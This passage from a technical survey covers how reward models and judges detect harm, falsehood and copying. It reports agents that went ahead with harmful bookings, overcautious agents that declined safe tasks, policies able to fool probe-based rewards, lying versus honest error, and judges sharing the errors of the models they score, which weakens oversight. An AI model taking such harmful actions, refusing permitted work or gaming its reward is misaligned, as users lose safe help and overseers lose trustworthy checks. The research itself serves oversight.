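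In other cases people disagree even though they all have the same information. Suppose ten people label a sarcastic reply. Six see nothing wrong with it, and the four who find it toxic all belong to the group it mocks. A developer who goes by majority vote will label the reply harmless in the training data, just as if all ten had agreed. Hartmann and colleagues recommend scores that reflect how far people agree, so this reply would score about 0.4. That preserves the disagreement, but the developer must still decide whose reaction counts and how high a score is too high.

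### Harm that appears only across several pages

An AI agent can cause harm by acting on a request and pages that are each harmless on their own. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that read email, fill in forms and confirm bookings. In one task, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. One page records that she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Another lists the hot tub at 40 °C, so the booking puts her at risk.

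The benchmark contains 150 rules of this kind. Each combines a fact about a person, a fact about an item and a link between the two, and no page holds both facts. With I as the instruction and o₁ to oₙ as the pages, the researchers require:

harm(I) = false, harm(oᵢ) = false for every page, harm(I, o₁, …, oₙ) = true

Each of the 600 scenarios built from these rules has five versions. In the main version, the agent has to combine the facts itself. A safe version changes one fact, for example by lowering the water temperature to 32 °C. The other three state the danger in a single sentence, either in the colleague's email or in the user's instruction.

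The researchers showed annotators individual pages to check that no page revealed the danger by itself. The annotators saw a risk in 2 of 144 judgements of pages found only in the harmful version, and in 3 of 144 judgements of pages found only in the safe version.

A model does far better when it receives all the pages. With them, gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, detected between 85.7% and 93.3% of the harmful cases, depending on where the fact about the person appeared. This test did not measure false alarms. In a separate check, the model received the harmful and safe versions together and classified each one. It labeled 126 of 1,200 harmful cases safe and 30 of 1,200 safe cases harmful. Having both versions to compare probably made this check easier.

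Agents often went ahead with the harmful action anyway, at rates from 17.5% to 91.6% across the general-purpose open-weight and flagship models. The rates fell to between 1.1% and 22.0% when the user stated the danger. Claude Opus 5.5 never took the harmful action in the main version, but it completed only 78.4% of the safe tasks. Zhou and colleagues also questioned some of the less cautious models about the same pages, with reasoning switched on, and these models advised stopping in 90% to 97% of harmful cases and 9% to 15% of safe ones. A judge with access to the pages could therefore give a useful training signal even to an agent that fails to act on them.

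The danger to Mei is text-determined for a scorer that receives every page, but fact-dependent for one that receives only the request and the final booking. Even a full record of the agent's work may not be enough, because in some scenarios the medical fact was in a separate email that the agent had no need to open. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never opened that email with reasoning off, and opened it in only 6% of runs with reasoning on. It made the harmful booking in 98.7% and 92.7% of runs, respectively. In most of these runs, a complete record of what the agent had read would not mention the pregnancy.

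### Harm that appears only across many answers

Rauh and colleagues distinguish instance harm, which a single output can cause, from distributional harm, which appears only across many outputs. For example, the phrase "he was a doctor" is harmless on its own, but a language model may reinforce a stereotype if it calls doctors "he" far more often than anything else when the prompt leaves their gender open. Of the 17 benchmarks they compare, 13 measure distributional harm.

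Scoring answers one at a time cannot correct such a pattern by itself. Suppose a policy writes short stories about a doctor and uses "he" in a share p of them and "she" in the rest. If the scorer gives the two kinds of story the scores r_he and r_she, the average reward is:

p · r_he + (1 − p) · r_she

The expected reward is linear in the probability of writing "he" rather than "she". If one pronoun scores higher, the best policy always writes that pronoun. If the scores are equal, every mixture earns the same reward. No choice of scores therefore makes an even split the only best policy.

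With a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each story's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the starting policy wrote "he" 90% of the time, "she" would need a bonus of β ln 9, or about 2.2β, to produce an even split. A scorer cannot work out this bonus from one story, because the bonus depends on the 90% figure, which comes from counting many stories. If the starting policy had instead written "she" 90% of the time, the same bonus would raise that share to almost 99%.

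A developer must collect enough answers before scoring them as a set. A policy that uses "he" and "she" equally often will write "he" in at least seven of ten stories about 17% of the time. A 70% share in ten stories is therefore weak evidence of a skew, but in a thousand stories it would be almost impossible by chance.

The developer also needs a target, which could be an even split or the actual share of women among doctors in some country. Using the actual share requires outside statistics. The choice of words to compare can affect the result too. Rauh and colleagues mention earlier work in which measured gender bias differed between terms such as "female" and "girl". They also warn against comparing how often a model writes "gay marriage" and "straight marriage", because people rarely specify that a marriage is straight.

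Finally, the training algorithm has to turn the score for the set into rewards for individual answers. It could subtract a little from the reward for every "he" story while the share of such stories is above the target. The same story would then get different rewards depending on the others in the set.

Derczynski and colleagues note that some outputs become harmful only with repeated use. For example, hundreds of unwanted messages to the same person amount to harassment, though a single one may be a nuisance. A scorer that receives one message at a time cannot detect the repetition.

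Some distributional harms also depend on outside facts. Rauh and colleagues consider a model unfair if it answers questions about one group less accurately than questions about another. Detecting this requires many answers about each group and a way to check which are correct.

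## False statements judged from memory

A scorer that cannot look anything up can still compare a claim with what it learned in training. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 methods for doing this on nine datasets of atomic claims, which are single checkable statements such as "The city of Zürich is in Switzerland". Most of the tests used three small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Phi-4-mini.

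### Asking, measuring probability and probing

The simplest method is to ask the model whether a claim is true. The prompt gives ten worked examples and tells the model to explain its reasoning in a sentence or two, then write TRUE or FALSE. Even a small error in a date or number makes a claim false.

Another method uses the probability of the claim itself. A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole claim:

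P(y) = P(y₁) · P(y₂ | y₁) · … · P(y_N | y₁, …, y_{N−1})

A model that has learned the fact gives "Switzerland" a much higher probability than "Sweden" after "The city of Zürich is in", so the true claim scores higher. However, the score is a product of token probabilities, so it also falls when a claim is long or oddly worded. A variant called perplexity corrects for length but still penalizes unusual wording.

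The last method trains a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally for each token at each layer. Vazhentsev and colleagues built a probe called INTRA, which works in three steps:

1. At each layer, it takes a weighted average of the activations for all the tokens in the claim. It learns the weights in training.
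2. A linear classifier turns each average into a probability that the claim is true.
3. INTRA puts the probabilities from the different layers on a common scale and combines them in a weighted sum. It uses only the middle third of the layers, because the earliest and latest ones gave poor results.

The researchers trained INTRA on claims made from PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying popularity. They kept the training subjects and question templates out of the test claims, and they did not train the probe on any of the other eight datasets. Scalar reward models also end in a linear layer, so INTRA's results give some idea of what such a model could learn if its training labels reliably marked falsehoods.

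INTRA took about 0.06 seconds per claim, compared with 0.25 seconds for asking the model and 0.95 seconds for asking it with search results in the prompt. These differences matter in reinforcement learning, which may require millions of scores.

### What the accuracy figures mean for a reward

Vazhentsev and colleagues measured accuracy with ROC-AUC, the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen false claim as more suspect than a randomly chosen true one, counting ties as half. On a scale from 0 to 100, guessing scores 50. The court-record check in the earlier example ranks 85.5% of pairs correctly and ties on 14%, so it would score 92.5.

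Averaged over the datasets and the three small models, using the probability a model assigned to the claim scored 68.8, asking the model for a verdict scored 72.0, and INTRA scored 73.3. Most of INTRA's lead over asking came from Llama, which had also written the claims in the probe's training set. Giving the small models search results before asking for a verdict scored 77.5. GPT-4.1, a much larger model from 2025, scored 84.0 without search, so a larger model's memory helped more on average than giving a small model search results.

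If a developer used INTRA to choose between a true claim and a false one, they would pick the false one about 27% of the time. INTRA looks less reliable for flagging false claims. Suppose the scores of true and false claims follow bell curves of equal width, and the developer accepts wrongly flagging 5% of true claims. A scorer with a ROC-AUC of 73.3 would catch about 22% of the false claims, and one with 84.0 would catch about 41%.

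A reward model that has stored a wrong date will make the same mistake whenever that date comes up, and the policy can learn to repeat the error. Random errors would partly cancel out over many training examples.

ROC-AUC may also overstate how useful a score is in training. It compares claims about different subjects, so a method can raise its ROC-AUC by learning that claims about obscure people are often wrong. In reinforcement learning, the scorer usually has to rank several answers to the same question, and the subject's obscurity doesn't help with that.

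The averages also hide large differences between datasets. These are the scores for Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4.1 for comparison:

| Claims | Llama, asked | INTRA on Llama | Llama, asked with search | GPT-4.1, asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which country a city is in | 98.6 | 99.0 | 98.4 | 99.5 |
| Facts about well-known companies | 89.5 | 93.0 | 89.0 | 92.3 |
| Rare facts from long answers | 73.8 | 73.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 |
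| Real-world claims (AVeriTeC) | 62.9 | 66.7 | 74.4 | 76.7 |
| Claims in 25 languages (X-Fact) | 51.9 | 57.1 | 73.3 | 62.8 |

Memory is nearly enough to judge claims about which country a city is in, although Vazhentsev and colleagues suspect that methods now overfit such simple datasets because researchers have used them so often. Search helped Llama only on the last two datasets, which consist of claims that people made and fact-checkers assessed. Some of that gain may have come from finding the published fact-checks. On X-Fact, even GPT-4.1 without search did worse than the small Llama model with search. Llama scored low when asked about these claims partly because the small models often refused to judge claims in languages other than English.

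To test the effect of popularity, the researchers divided the PopQA claims into five groups by how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. INTRA did best in every group. The probability of the claim failed on the rarest subjects and became more useful as popularity rose. Asking the model worked relatively well on the rarest subjects but lost its advantage on popular ones.

Llama wrote the PopQA claims itself and got most of them wrong, so a probe could do well partly by detecting that a subject was unfamiliar. Grouping the claims by popularity reduces this effect but may not remove it, so INTRA's success with rare subjects does not show that the model had stored the facts. A probe that relies on unfamiliarity might correctly rate a false claim about Norbert Pellgrave as likely false, but it would probably rate a true claim about him the same way.

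### Facts a model has stored but cannot recall

A model can also store a fact and still fail to produce it when asked. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this failure from never having stored the fact, using WikiProfile, a benchmark of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One of them is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

The researchers test whether a model has stored, or encoded, a fact by giving it the passage that leads up to the fact and asking it to supply the missing name. The fact counts as encoded if the model is right in most of its eight attempts. To count as knowing the fact, the model must also answer four separate questions without the passage, getting each one right most of the time. For the fact that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk, two questions ask where Oasis first played, and two ask which famous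 band first played at the Boardwalk.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded between 95% and 98% of the facts. They could not recall 26% to 34% of the facts without reasoning, and 11% or 12% with it.

Gemini 3 Pro had encoded rare facts almost as often as popular ones, but it recalled them much less often. It had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most popular pages and 94.5% of those from the least popular. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. Reasoning raised recall by 11.3 percentage points for popular facts and 20.1 points for rare ones.

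These results suggest that a judge should reason before scoring, even when the question needs no calculation. In models designed to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Some of the latter may have been inferences or lucky guesses. A scalar reward model cannot write out its reasoning, so it may miss facts that a judge with the same weights would recall.

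A judge also has an advantage over a model answering a question, because it receives a candidate answer. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when asked about them in the order Wikipedia gives them and 74% when asked in reverse. In multiple-choice questions, which include the correct answer, the reverse order was no harder for any of the 13 models tested. A judge comparing a correct answer with a wrong one is in a similar position. A judge that sees only a wrong answer may have to recall the right one unaided. Calderon and colleagues did not test judges, so these conclusions about judges are inferred from how the models answered questions.

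Incomplete recall can also make a judge reject a well-supported answer. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models about little-known facts on which reliable sources disagree. For example, some sources give Mother Teresa's birth date as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. The best model, Kimi K3, gave both accounts for only 52.4% of the questions, although the three strongest models gave at least one account more than 97% of the time. A judge that remembers only one date could mark the other as false without any sign that the sources conflict.

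### Facts that a larger model still would not have

Larger models store more facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of WikiProfile facts that a model had failed to encode fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. But all these facts came from Wikipedia, and the researchers left out any that could change over time. A scorer could store nearly all such facts and still know little about recent events or private people.

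Making a model larger doesn't give it the result of an election held after its training, or a patient's prescription that appears only in a clinic's files. Someone could look up the election result, and a person with permission could supply the prescription. But search can't verify facts that were never recorded, such as a remark from a 1991 conversation that nobody wrote down.

Using a stronger judge also does little to make up for a missing document. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) asked three judges to find claims that a source document did not support. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims caught and the share of supported claims passed. Guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Every judge did far better with the document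 than any judge did without it, although the most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

A judge may give no sign that it lacks a fact, but a developer can measure its uncertainty and discard doubtful verdicts. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) used questions with known answers to set the minimum confidence for accepting a judge's verdict, and they sent less certain cases to web search. When they allowed up to 20% of accepted verdicts to be wrong, Qwen3-14B could judge only about 45% of answers to general trivia questions from memory. The error limit may not hold if the mix of questions differs from the one used to set the confidence threshold.

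### When the scorer and the policy make the same mistake

If a developer builds the policy and the reward model from the same pretrained model, both start with the same stored facts and errors. If the pretrained model learned that Wexcombe Pier opened in 1987, when it actually opened in 1991, the policy may write 1987 and the reward model may score that answer highly. An answer with the correct date would then receive a lower reward.

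Suppose a policy answers 200 of 1,000 questions wrongly. A scorer that gets 20% of facts wrong, independently of the policy, would recognise about 160 of the errors. But if the scorer makes the same mistake as the policy in 150 of the 200 cases, it can recognise at most 50. Its overall accuracy may be the same in both situations, so testing the scorer alone would not reveal the shared mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because they marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same wrong answer. In one case from *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67%, but their actual accuracies were 41% and 51%, respectively. The judges in that study gave higher scores to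 models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

Choosing a scorer from another company may not solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that errors were about as correlated between judges from different companies as between judges from the same company. This may be because companies train their models on much of the same text.

Adding judges helps less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated how many independent judges would carry as much information as a panel of nine. With k judges and an average correlation φ between their errors, the effective number is:

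k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. The test's labels included "contradiction", which describes how texts relate to each other, so the correlation could be different for remembered facts.

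These comparisons do not isolate the effect of building a policy and its scorer from one base model, and such a scorer might detect some of the policy's errors. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, asked 16 small models the same questions one at a time and in groups of five. Accuracy in the combined answers fell from 51.3% for the first question to 30.1% for the fifth. For most models, 22% to 27% of the facts were right in one format and wrong in the other, and the separate answer was usually the correct one. A scorer that checks each claim separately might therefore detect a mistake that the same weights produced in a long answer, but it would miss any error that the model makes in both formats.

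### False statements and lies

A lie, in the ordinary sense, is a statement the speaker believes is false and makes in order to deceive. If the policy writes that Pellgrave opened the pier in 1987 because it learned the wrong date, the false statement is a mistake. If it has the correct date available but writes 1987 because the user seems to want that answer, the statement is closer to a lie. A true statement can also be dishonest if the speaker believes it is false.

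We can apply the swap test to lying by changing what the policy believes while keeping the prompt, the answer and the history of the pier the same. The verdict changes, so lying is fact-dependent, but the missing fact is what the policy believes. An archive could show that the date is wrong, but not why the policy wrote it. A reward for accuracy therefore penalises an honest mistake and a lie equally.

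A model's beliefs are hard to establish from its answers. Earlier work had treated a question as beyond a model's knowledge if the model did not answer it correctly every time. In *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026) searched the public training data of one model, Pythia, and found documents containing the answer for 94.7% of such questions.

A wrong reply may not be a lie even if the training data contained the correct answer. Calderon and colleagues found many facts that models had stored but could not recall, and Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found that small models often lost track of facts in longer answers. Calling the reply a lie requires evidence that the model had access to the correct fact as it wrote the false one. A probe on the model's activations may provide some of that evidence, but a probe trained to predict factual errors does not measure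 intent to deceive.

### Using activations as a reward

In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire used probes to train the language model Gemma 3 12B to make fewer false claims and to correct those it made. The probes took their input from a frozen copy of the same model.

To get labels, the researchers first had Gemma write long answers to about 21,000 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro then used web search to check roughly 5 million claims in those answers. It found support for 65%, marked 23% as unsupported and left the rest undecided. The researchers trained one probe to find checkable claims and another to predict which were unsupported. They trained two more to predict whether Gemini would accept a correction or a retraction.

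Reinforcement learning then worked as follows:

1. The policy writes an answer, and the first two probes flag claims with an estimated probability of at least 0.7 of being unsupported.
2. For each flagged claim, the policy chooses to maintain, correct or retract it, and writes a short passage doing so.
3. If the policy corrects or retracts the claim, the matching probe estimates how likely the passage is to have dealt with the error. That estimate becomes the main part of the reward.
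4. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring passages more likely.

A correction could receive a reward of up to 0.95 and a retraction at most 0.65, which gave the policy an incentive to supply the right fact when it could. The original Gemma model also checked that each passage was readable and specific. Because the probes used a frozen copy, the policy could not gain reward merely by changing its own activations, though it could still have learned to write text that the probes scored wrongly.

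The researchers used outside evidence to train the probes, and the reward then required no further searches. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818. Using Gemini with web search for the same steps would have cost an estimated $344,064.

The full system reduced false claims by 58% when the policy wrote 32 versions of each correction or retraction and the probes helped select one. Of that reduction, 10 points came from the trained policy making fewer errors in its ordinary answers. Another 35 points came from inserting corrections and retractions as it wrote, which led it to make fewer errors in the rest of the answer. Resolving the flagged errors themselves added 13 points. Training was responsible for only part of the gain, since the original model reduced false claims by about 31% with the same monitoring and its own corrections inserted.

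The policy's ordinary answers contained an average of 63.4 checkable claims after training, compared with 63.6 before, so the improvement did not come from saying less. Gemini judged the final results with much the same prompts and tools that produced the training labels, so any consistent mistakes in its checking could have affected both.

Gemma's activations also contained information that was missing from its written ratings. The researchers generated 256 corrections or retractions for each error and selected one using either the probes or the written ratings. Selecting with the probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often.

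A probe cannot recover a fact that the model never learned. Of the original model's attempts to correct an unsupported claim, 72.9% failed to address the error and 14.7% fixed it. Retracting a claim requires less knowledge, and 69.4% of the model's retractions correctly withdrew the mistake. If Gemma had no information about Pellgrave, its activations might still indicate uncertainty. That would be enough to make it withdraw the conviction claim, but not to produce the court's actual decision.

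A confident false belief is harder to detect, because the activations may resemble those for a true claim. In tests of the full system, the probes missed 44% of the trained policy's false claims. Of the false claims the probes caught, the policy corrected 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled the other 42%. Some of these failures probably came from missing knowledge, but the results do not separate them from failures caused by poor detection or careless rewriting.

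After training, the policy also stopped defending true claims. The probes wrongly flagged about one true claim per answer, and the original model maintained between 29% and 43% of them. The reward gave points only for corrections and retractions, and the trained policy maintained none. If a probe wrongly flagged Pellgrave's real address or the correct opening date of the pier, the trained policy would probably withdraw or change it.

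## Copied text and comparison with a corpus

A sentence is copied if the writer took it from an earlier text, so no feature of the sentence itself can establish that it was copied. A text-only reward model may even give a high score to a line copied from a published novel, since such lines are often well written.

When the earlier text is in the prompt, a scorer can compare the output with it directly, but some rewards encourage copying. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) examines a reward for answers supported by supplied documents. Sentences the models wrote themselves failed the support check 2.3 to 4.4 times as often as copied ones, so among answers to the same question, those that copied more received higher rewards. A penalty reduced copying, but the policy then declined 64.5% of the questions and wrote more empty sentences.

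### Passages that a scorer remembers

A text-only reward model can recognise a copied passage if it memorised the original in training. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured how much of 200 books 14 models could reproduce word for word, in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books, but there were exceptions. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of *1984* and the first *Harry Potter*, but only about 0.6% of passages sampled from a collection of nearly 200,000 books. Passages that it had at least a 1% chance of reproducing exactly made up about 91% of *Harry Potter*, compared with 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel.

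Models of similar size also memorised different books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist*, compared with 6% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% for DeepSeek 67B. A policy built on Llama could therefore copy many passages that a scorer built on Qwen would not recognise.

A scorer is most likely to recognise the passages that people quote most often, and quoting those is often harmless. Phi 4, for example, which Microsoft did not train on whole copyrighted books, could still reproduce lines from the King James Bible and from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, probably because so many websites repeat them. A scorer would probably not recognise text copied from *A Ledger of Small Tides*.

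A scorer might instead treat very predictable wording as a sign of copying. Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, tested this on Pythia, whose training data is public. They collected six-token runs in which Pythia gave every token a probability of at least 0.9. Only 41% of these occurred in the training data, although the search may have missed some because it divided words into tokens differently from Pythia.

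A model's high confidence in predicting a passage is stronger evidence of copying when the passage is long. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama models on books published after the models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no 50-token passage came near their threshold for memorisation. A long passage that a model predicts with high confidence was therefore almost certainly in its training data. Low confidence does not show that a passage is original, because the model may not have memorised the source.

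### Searching a corpus

A developer who holds the policy's training data can search it for the policy's sentences. Scanning trillions of tokens for every phrase would take far too long, so Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, sort the corpus in advance using a suffix array. A suffix is everything from a given position to the end of the text. For a corpus consisting only of "the harbour put on its lights", the suffixes in alphabetical order are:

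| Starting position | Suffix |
|---|---|
| 2 | harbour put on its lights |
| 5 | its lights |
| 6 | lights |
| 4 | on its lights |
| 3 | put on its lights |
| 1 | the harbour put on its lights |

The suffix array is the first column: 2, 5, 6, 4, 3, 1. To find "put on", the program checks the middle of the list to see which half the phrase must be in, then repeats with that half. About 42 steps are enough for a list of 4.6 trillion entries. All suffixes that begin with the same phrase are next to each other, so the program can also count how many times the phrase occurs by finding the first and last of them.

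Infini-gram needs 7 bytes of disk per token and can count a phrase in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens in under 20 milliseconds on average. At that rate, an index of ten trillion tokens would take up 70 terabytes, far more than a reward model's weights could hold. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compresses the index to 44% of the size of the text, but its searches are slower. Counting a short phrase takes up to 0.4 seconds, and counting a long one can take 25 seconds.

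OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in April 2025, uses infini-gram to check whole answers from the institute's OLMo models. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a search of the models' full training data, about 4.6 trillion tokens. The main steps are as follows:

1. For each position in the answer, the program finds the longest run of tokens starting there that occurs word for word in the training data. This takes one lookup. If the rest of the answer is not in the corpus, the program finds where it would belong in the sorted list, and one of the two neighbouring entries shares the longest possible beginning with it.
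2. It discards any run that lies inside a longer one. The remaining runs are the maximal matching spans. A span cannot continue past the end of a sentence.
3. It filters out common phrases. For each span, it multiplies together the frequencies of the individual tokens in the training data. Long spans and rare words give small products, and the program keeps the spans with the smallest ones. The number it keeps is 5% of the number of tokens in the answer, rounded up.
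4. It retrieves up to ten documents for each span, merges overlapping spans and ranks the documents by their relevance to the conversation.

In the researchers' test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, the search took an average of 4.46 seconds to find the spans and retrieve the documents. This is quick enough for a person reading one answer, but checking a million answers one after another would take about 52 days. A developer using the search in training would need to run many copies in parallel or check only some of the answers.

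### Matching the harbour sentence

Suppose *A Ledger of Small Tides* is in the training data. These are some of the matches that the search would find in the answer about Norbert Pellgrave:

| Match starts at | Longest match | Result of step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "At" | The whole harbour sentence, 20 words | Kept |
| "dusk" | The last 19 words of the same sentence | Discarded, because it lies inside the first match |
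| "In" | "In 2011 a court", 4 words | Kept |

The filter then compares the two remaining spans. For simplicity, this example treats each word as one token. If "in" and "a" each account for one in 50 words in the corpus, and "2011" and "court" each account for one in 5,000, the product of the word frequencies for "In 2011 a court" is about 10⁻¹¹. Even if every word in the harbour sentence were as common as "in", its product would be about 10⁻³⁴, so the harbour sentence ranks far ahead.

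The answer is about 70 tokens long, so OLMoTrace would keep four spans, and the other three would probably be harmless phrases. It would also keep some spans from an original answer if any of its wording matched the corpus. This suits a tool that shows readers where wording may have come from, but a developer who wanted to penalise copying would need a fixed threshold instead.

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives 50 tokens, or about 37 words, as the usual minimum for showing that a model has memorised a passage. Shorter matches can be coincidences, since a phrase such as "two cups on the table" could come from a particular book or from ordinary English. A strict 50-token minimum would miss the harbour sentence, which has only 20 words but is worded oddly enough to make coincidence unlikely. A much lower minimum would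 penalise stock phrases.

### When the words change

Small edits split an exact match into shorter ones. If the policy changes "widow" to "duchess", the 20-word match with the novel becomes two matches of 11 and 8 words. If it also changes "lights" to "lamps" and "slowly" to "calmly", the longest match is the 7 words "At dusk the harbour put on its".

The same thing happens in code when a programmer renames variables and functions. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) replaced some of the repeated names in code fragments with random strings, then searched for the originals among 100,000 snippets. They scored each method by how high it ranked the true source. A method would score 100 if it always ranked the source first and 50 if it always ranked it second.

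On 60-token fragments, OLMoTrace scored 44.3 and the researchers' method scored 89.6. Their method converts each snippet into a list of numbers that represents its content, and finds the 100 snippets whose lists are most similar to the fragment's. It then compares the fragment with those 100 using fingerprints, which are short codes computed from small pieces of text. Renaming a variable changes only the fingerprints of the pieces that contain it, so most of the others still match. The comparison may favour the new method somewhat, because only half of its test fragments seem to have gone through the renaming step. OLMoTrace did better on fragments of seven tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable.

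Similar methods may find a lightly edited sentence, but a writer can also copy a plot or a set of characters without reusing any sentence. American courts have treated such copying as possible infringement since at least 1930. For *COPYBENCH*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024) asked language models for original stories and compared them with well-known novels. They counted a story as copying events if it included more than five from a list of about 20 in the novel, and as copying characters if it reused more than a set number of names.

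The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 copied text word for word in 0.2% of tests and copied characters from protected books in 4.5%. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the rates were 10.5% and 15.6%. Blocking phrases from the books as the model wrote reduced word-for-word copying but did not reduce copying of events and characters. These models are old now, but the blocking method would have the same weakness with newer ones because it checks only the wording.

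A judge can assess these wider similarities if it receives both texts. Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, built such a judge based on EU copyright law. It rates how similar the texts are in writing style, narrative voice, characters, plot, scenes and fictional world. Four more ratings cover possible defences: parody, pastiche, quotation, and stock elements that any story in the genre might contain.

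Researchers trained a small Llama model on translations of old Dutch literature until it reproduced the passages almost exactly, and then trained it to forget some of the works. Exact matches with those works fell to zero. Average similarity in style and content fell from nearly 1 to roughly 0.2–0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the judge still rated some outputs as very similar or nearly identical in their characters or fictional world. A search for exact matches would have missed all of these outputs. The researchers tested the judge on examples they had made, and lawyers have yet to confirm that its scores correspond to infringement.

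The judge also needs someone to supply the right source. An exact-phrase search cannot find a novel from its plot, so a developer would need a search that compares meaning, or a list of works to check.

### What a match does not settle

A match shows that the same words occur in another document, which may not be their original source. In one example from Liu, Blanton and colleagues, OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, and the search found the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" in fan fiction about hobbits. They warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the model to write the words.

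Even if the search finds the right novel, several questions remain about whether the policy's use of the harbour sentence is harmful:

| Question | What could answer it |
|---|---|
| Has the publisher allowed this use? | The licence or contract |
| Is the novel in the public domain? | Its publication date, the author's date of death and the law of the country |
| Is this a permitted quotation? | The purpose, the amount quoted and the credit given to the author |
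| Did the policy produce the sentence independently? | Whether the novel, or another text quoting it, was in the training data |

The answer helps with the third question because it gives the sentence without quotation marks, credit or comment, so a defence of quotation would be weak. The other questions require outside records. Copyright generally allows two writers to arrive at the same words independently, though coincidence becomes less plausible as the match gets longer.

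The verdict also depends on which standard the developer has chosen. Chen, Asai and colleagues distinguish plagiarism, a failure to give credit, from copyright infringement. Copying a long passage with full credit may infringe copyright even though it isn't plagiarism. Copyright does not generally protect facts and ideas, so restating someone's findings without credit may be plagiarism but not infringement.

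Developers can deal with some licensing questions before the policy writes anything. In *Anchored Decoding*, He, Hayase and colleagues (2026) trained a small model only on text with permissive licences, then limited how far a larger model could depart from the small model's predictions as it wrote. The small model saw little protected text in training, so the limit makes long copied passages less likely. The method closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the two models while keeping the larger model's fluency and accuracy close to their original levels.

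### Training a policy to prefer paraphrases

Another approach is to train the policy not to repeat what it has memorised. In *ParaPO*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) tested which passages from a million web documents a policy could continue almost word for word. They kept the 16,000 closest matches and had a larger model paraphrase each one. They then used direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model, to train the policy to prefer the paraphrase to the original.

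The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The book and web columns show the percentage of test passages that the model reproduced largely word for word. The creative writing column shows the percentage of 11-token sequences in the model's stories, poems and speeches that also appear in a large corpus. The last column shows how often the model could recite a public-domain text on request.

| Training | Books | Web | Creative writing | Requested quotations |
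|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6 | 33.4 | 17.3 | 26.5 |
| ParaPO | 1.6 | 21.6 | 12.9 | 1.5 |
| ParaPO with random passages | 12.6 | 24.4 | 15.2 | 15.5 |
| Unlearning the test books | 0.0 | 28.3 | 17.7 | 17.0 |

ParaPO reduced copying from books that were not in its training pairs, whereas unlearning mainly affected the books it targeted. But ParaPO also nearly eliminated the model's ability to quote when asked. To preserve this ability, the researchers trained another model, Tulu 3 8B, with an instruction that either allowed or forbade copying, and mixed in ordinary preference data. With copying allowed, the model recalled 27.5% of the quotations, down from 28.0% before training. With copying forbidden, its score for copying web passages fell from 19.9 to 7.6. Its score on one test of following instructions also fell, from 32.8 to 23.9.

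The researchers tested only models with up to 8 billion parameters, and larger models may have much more memorised text to suppress, including personal data. The training also does not directly target copied plots or characters.

### What the same pairs could teach a reward model

A developer might train a separate reward model on the ParaPO pairs and use it to score other policies. Each pair would contain a memorised passage, labelled as worse, and its paraphrase, labelled as better. The original policy has memorised the passage but not the paraphrase. A separate reward model may have memorised neither, and the pair does not include the passage's source document.

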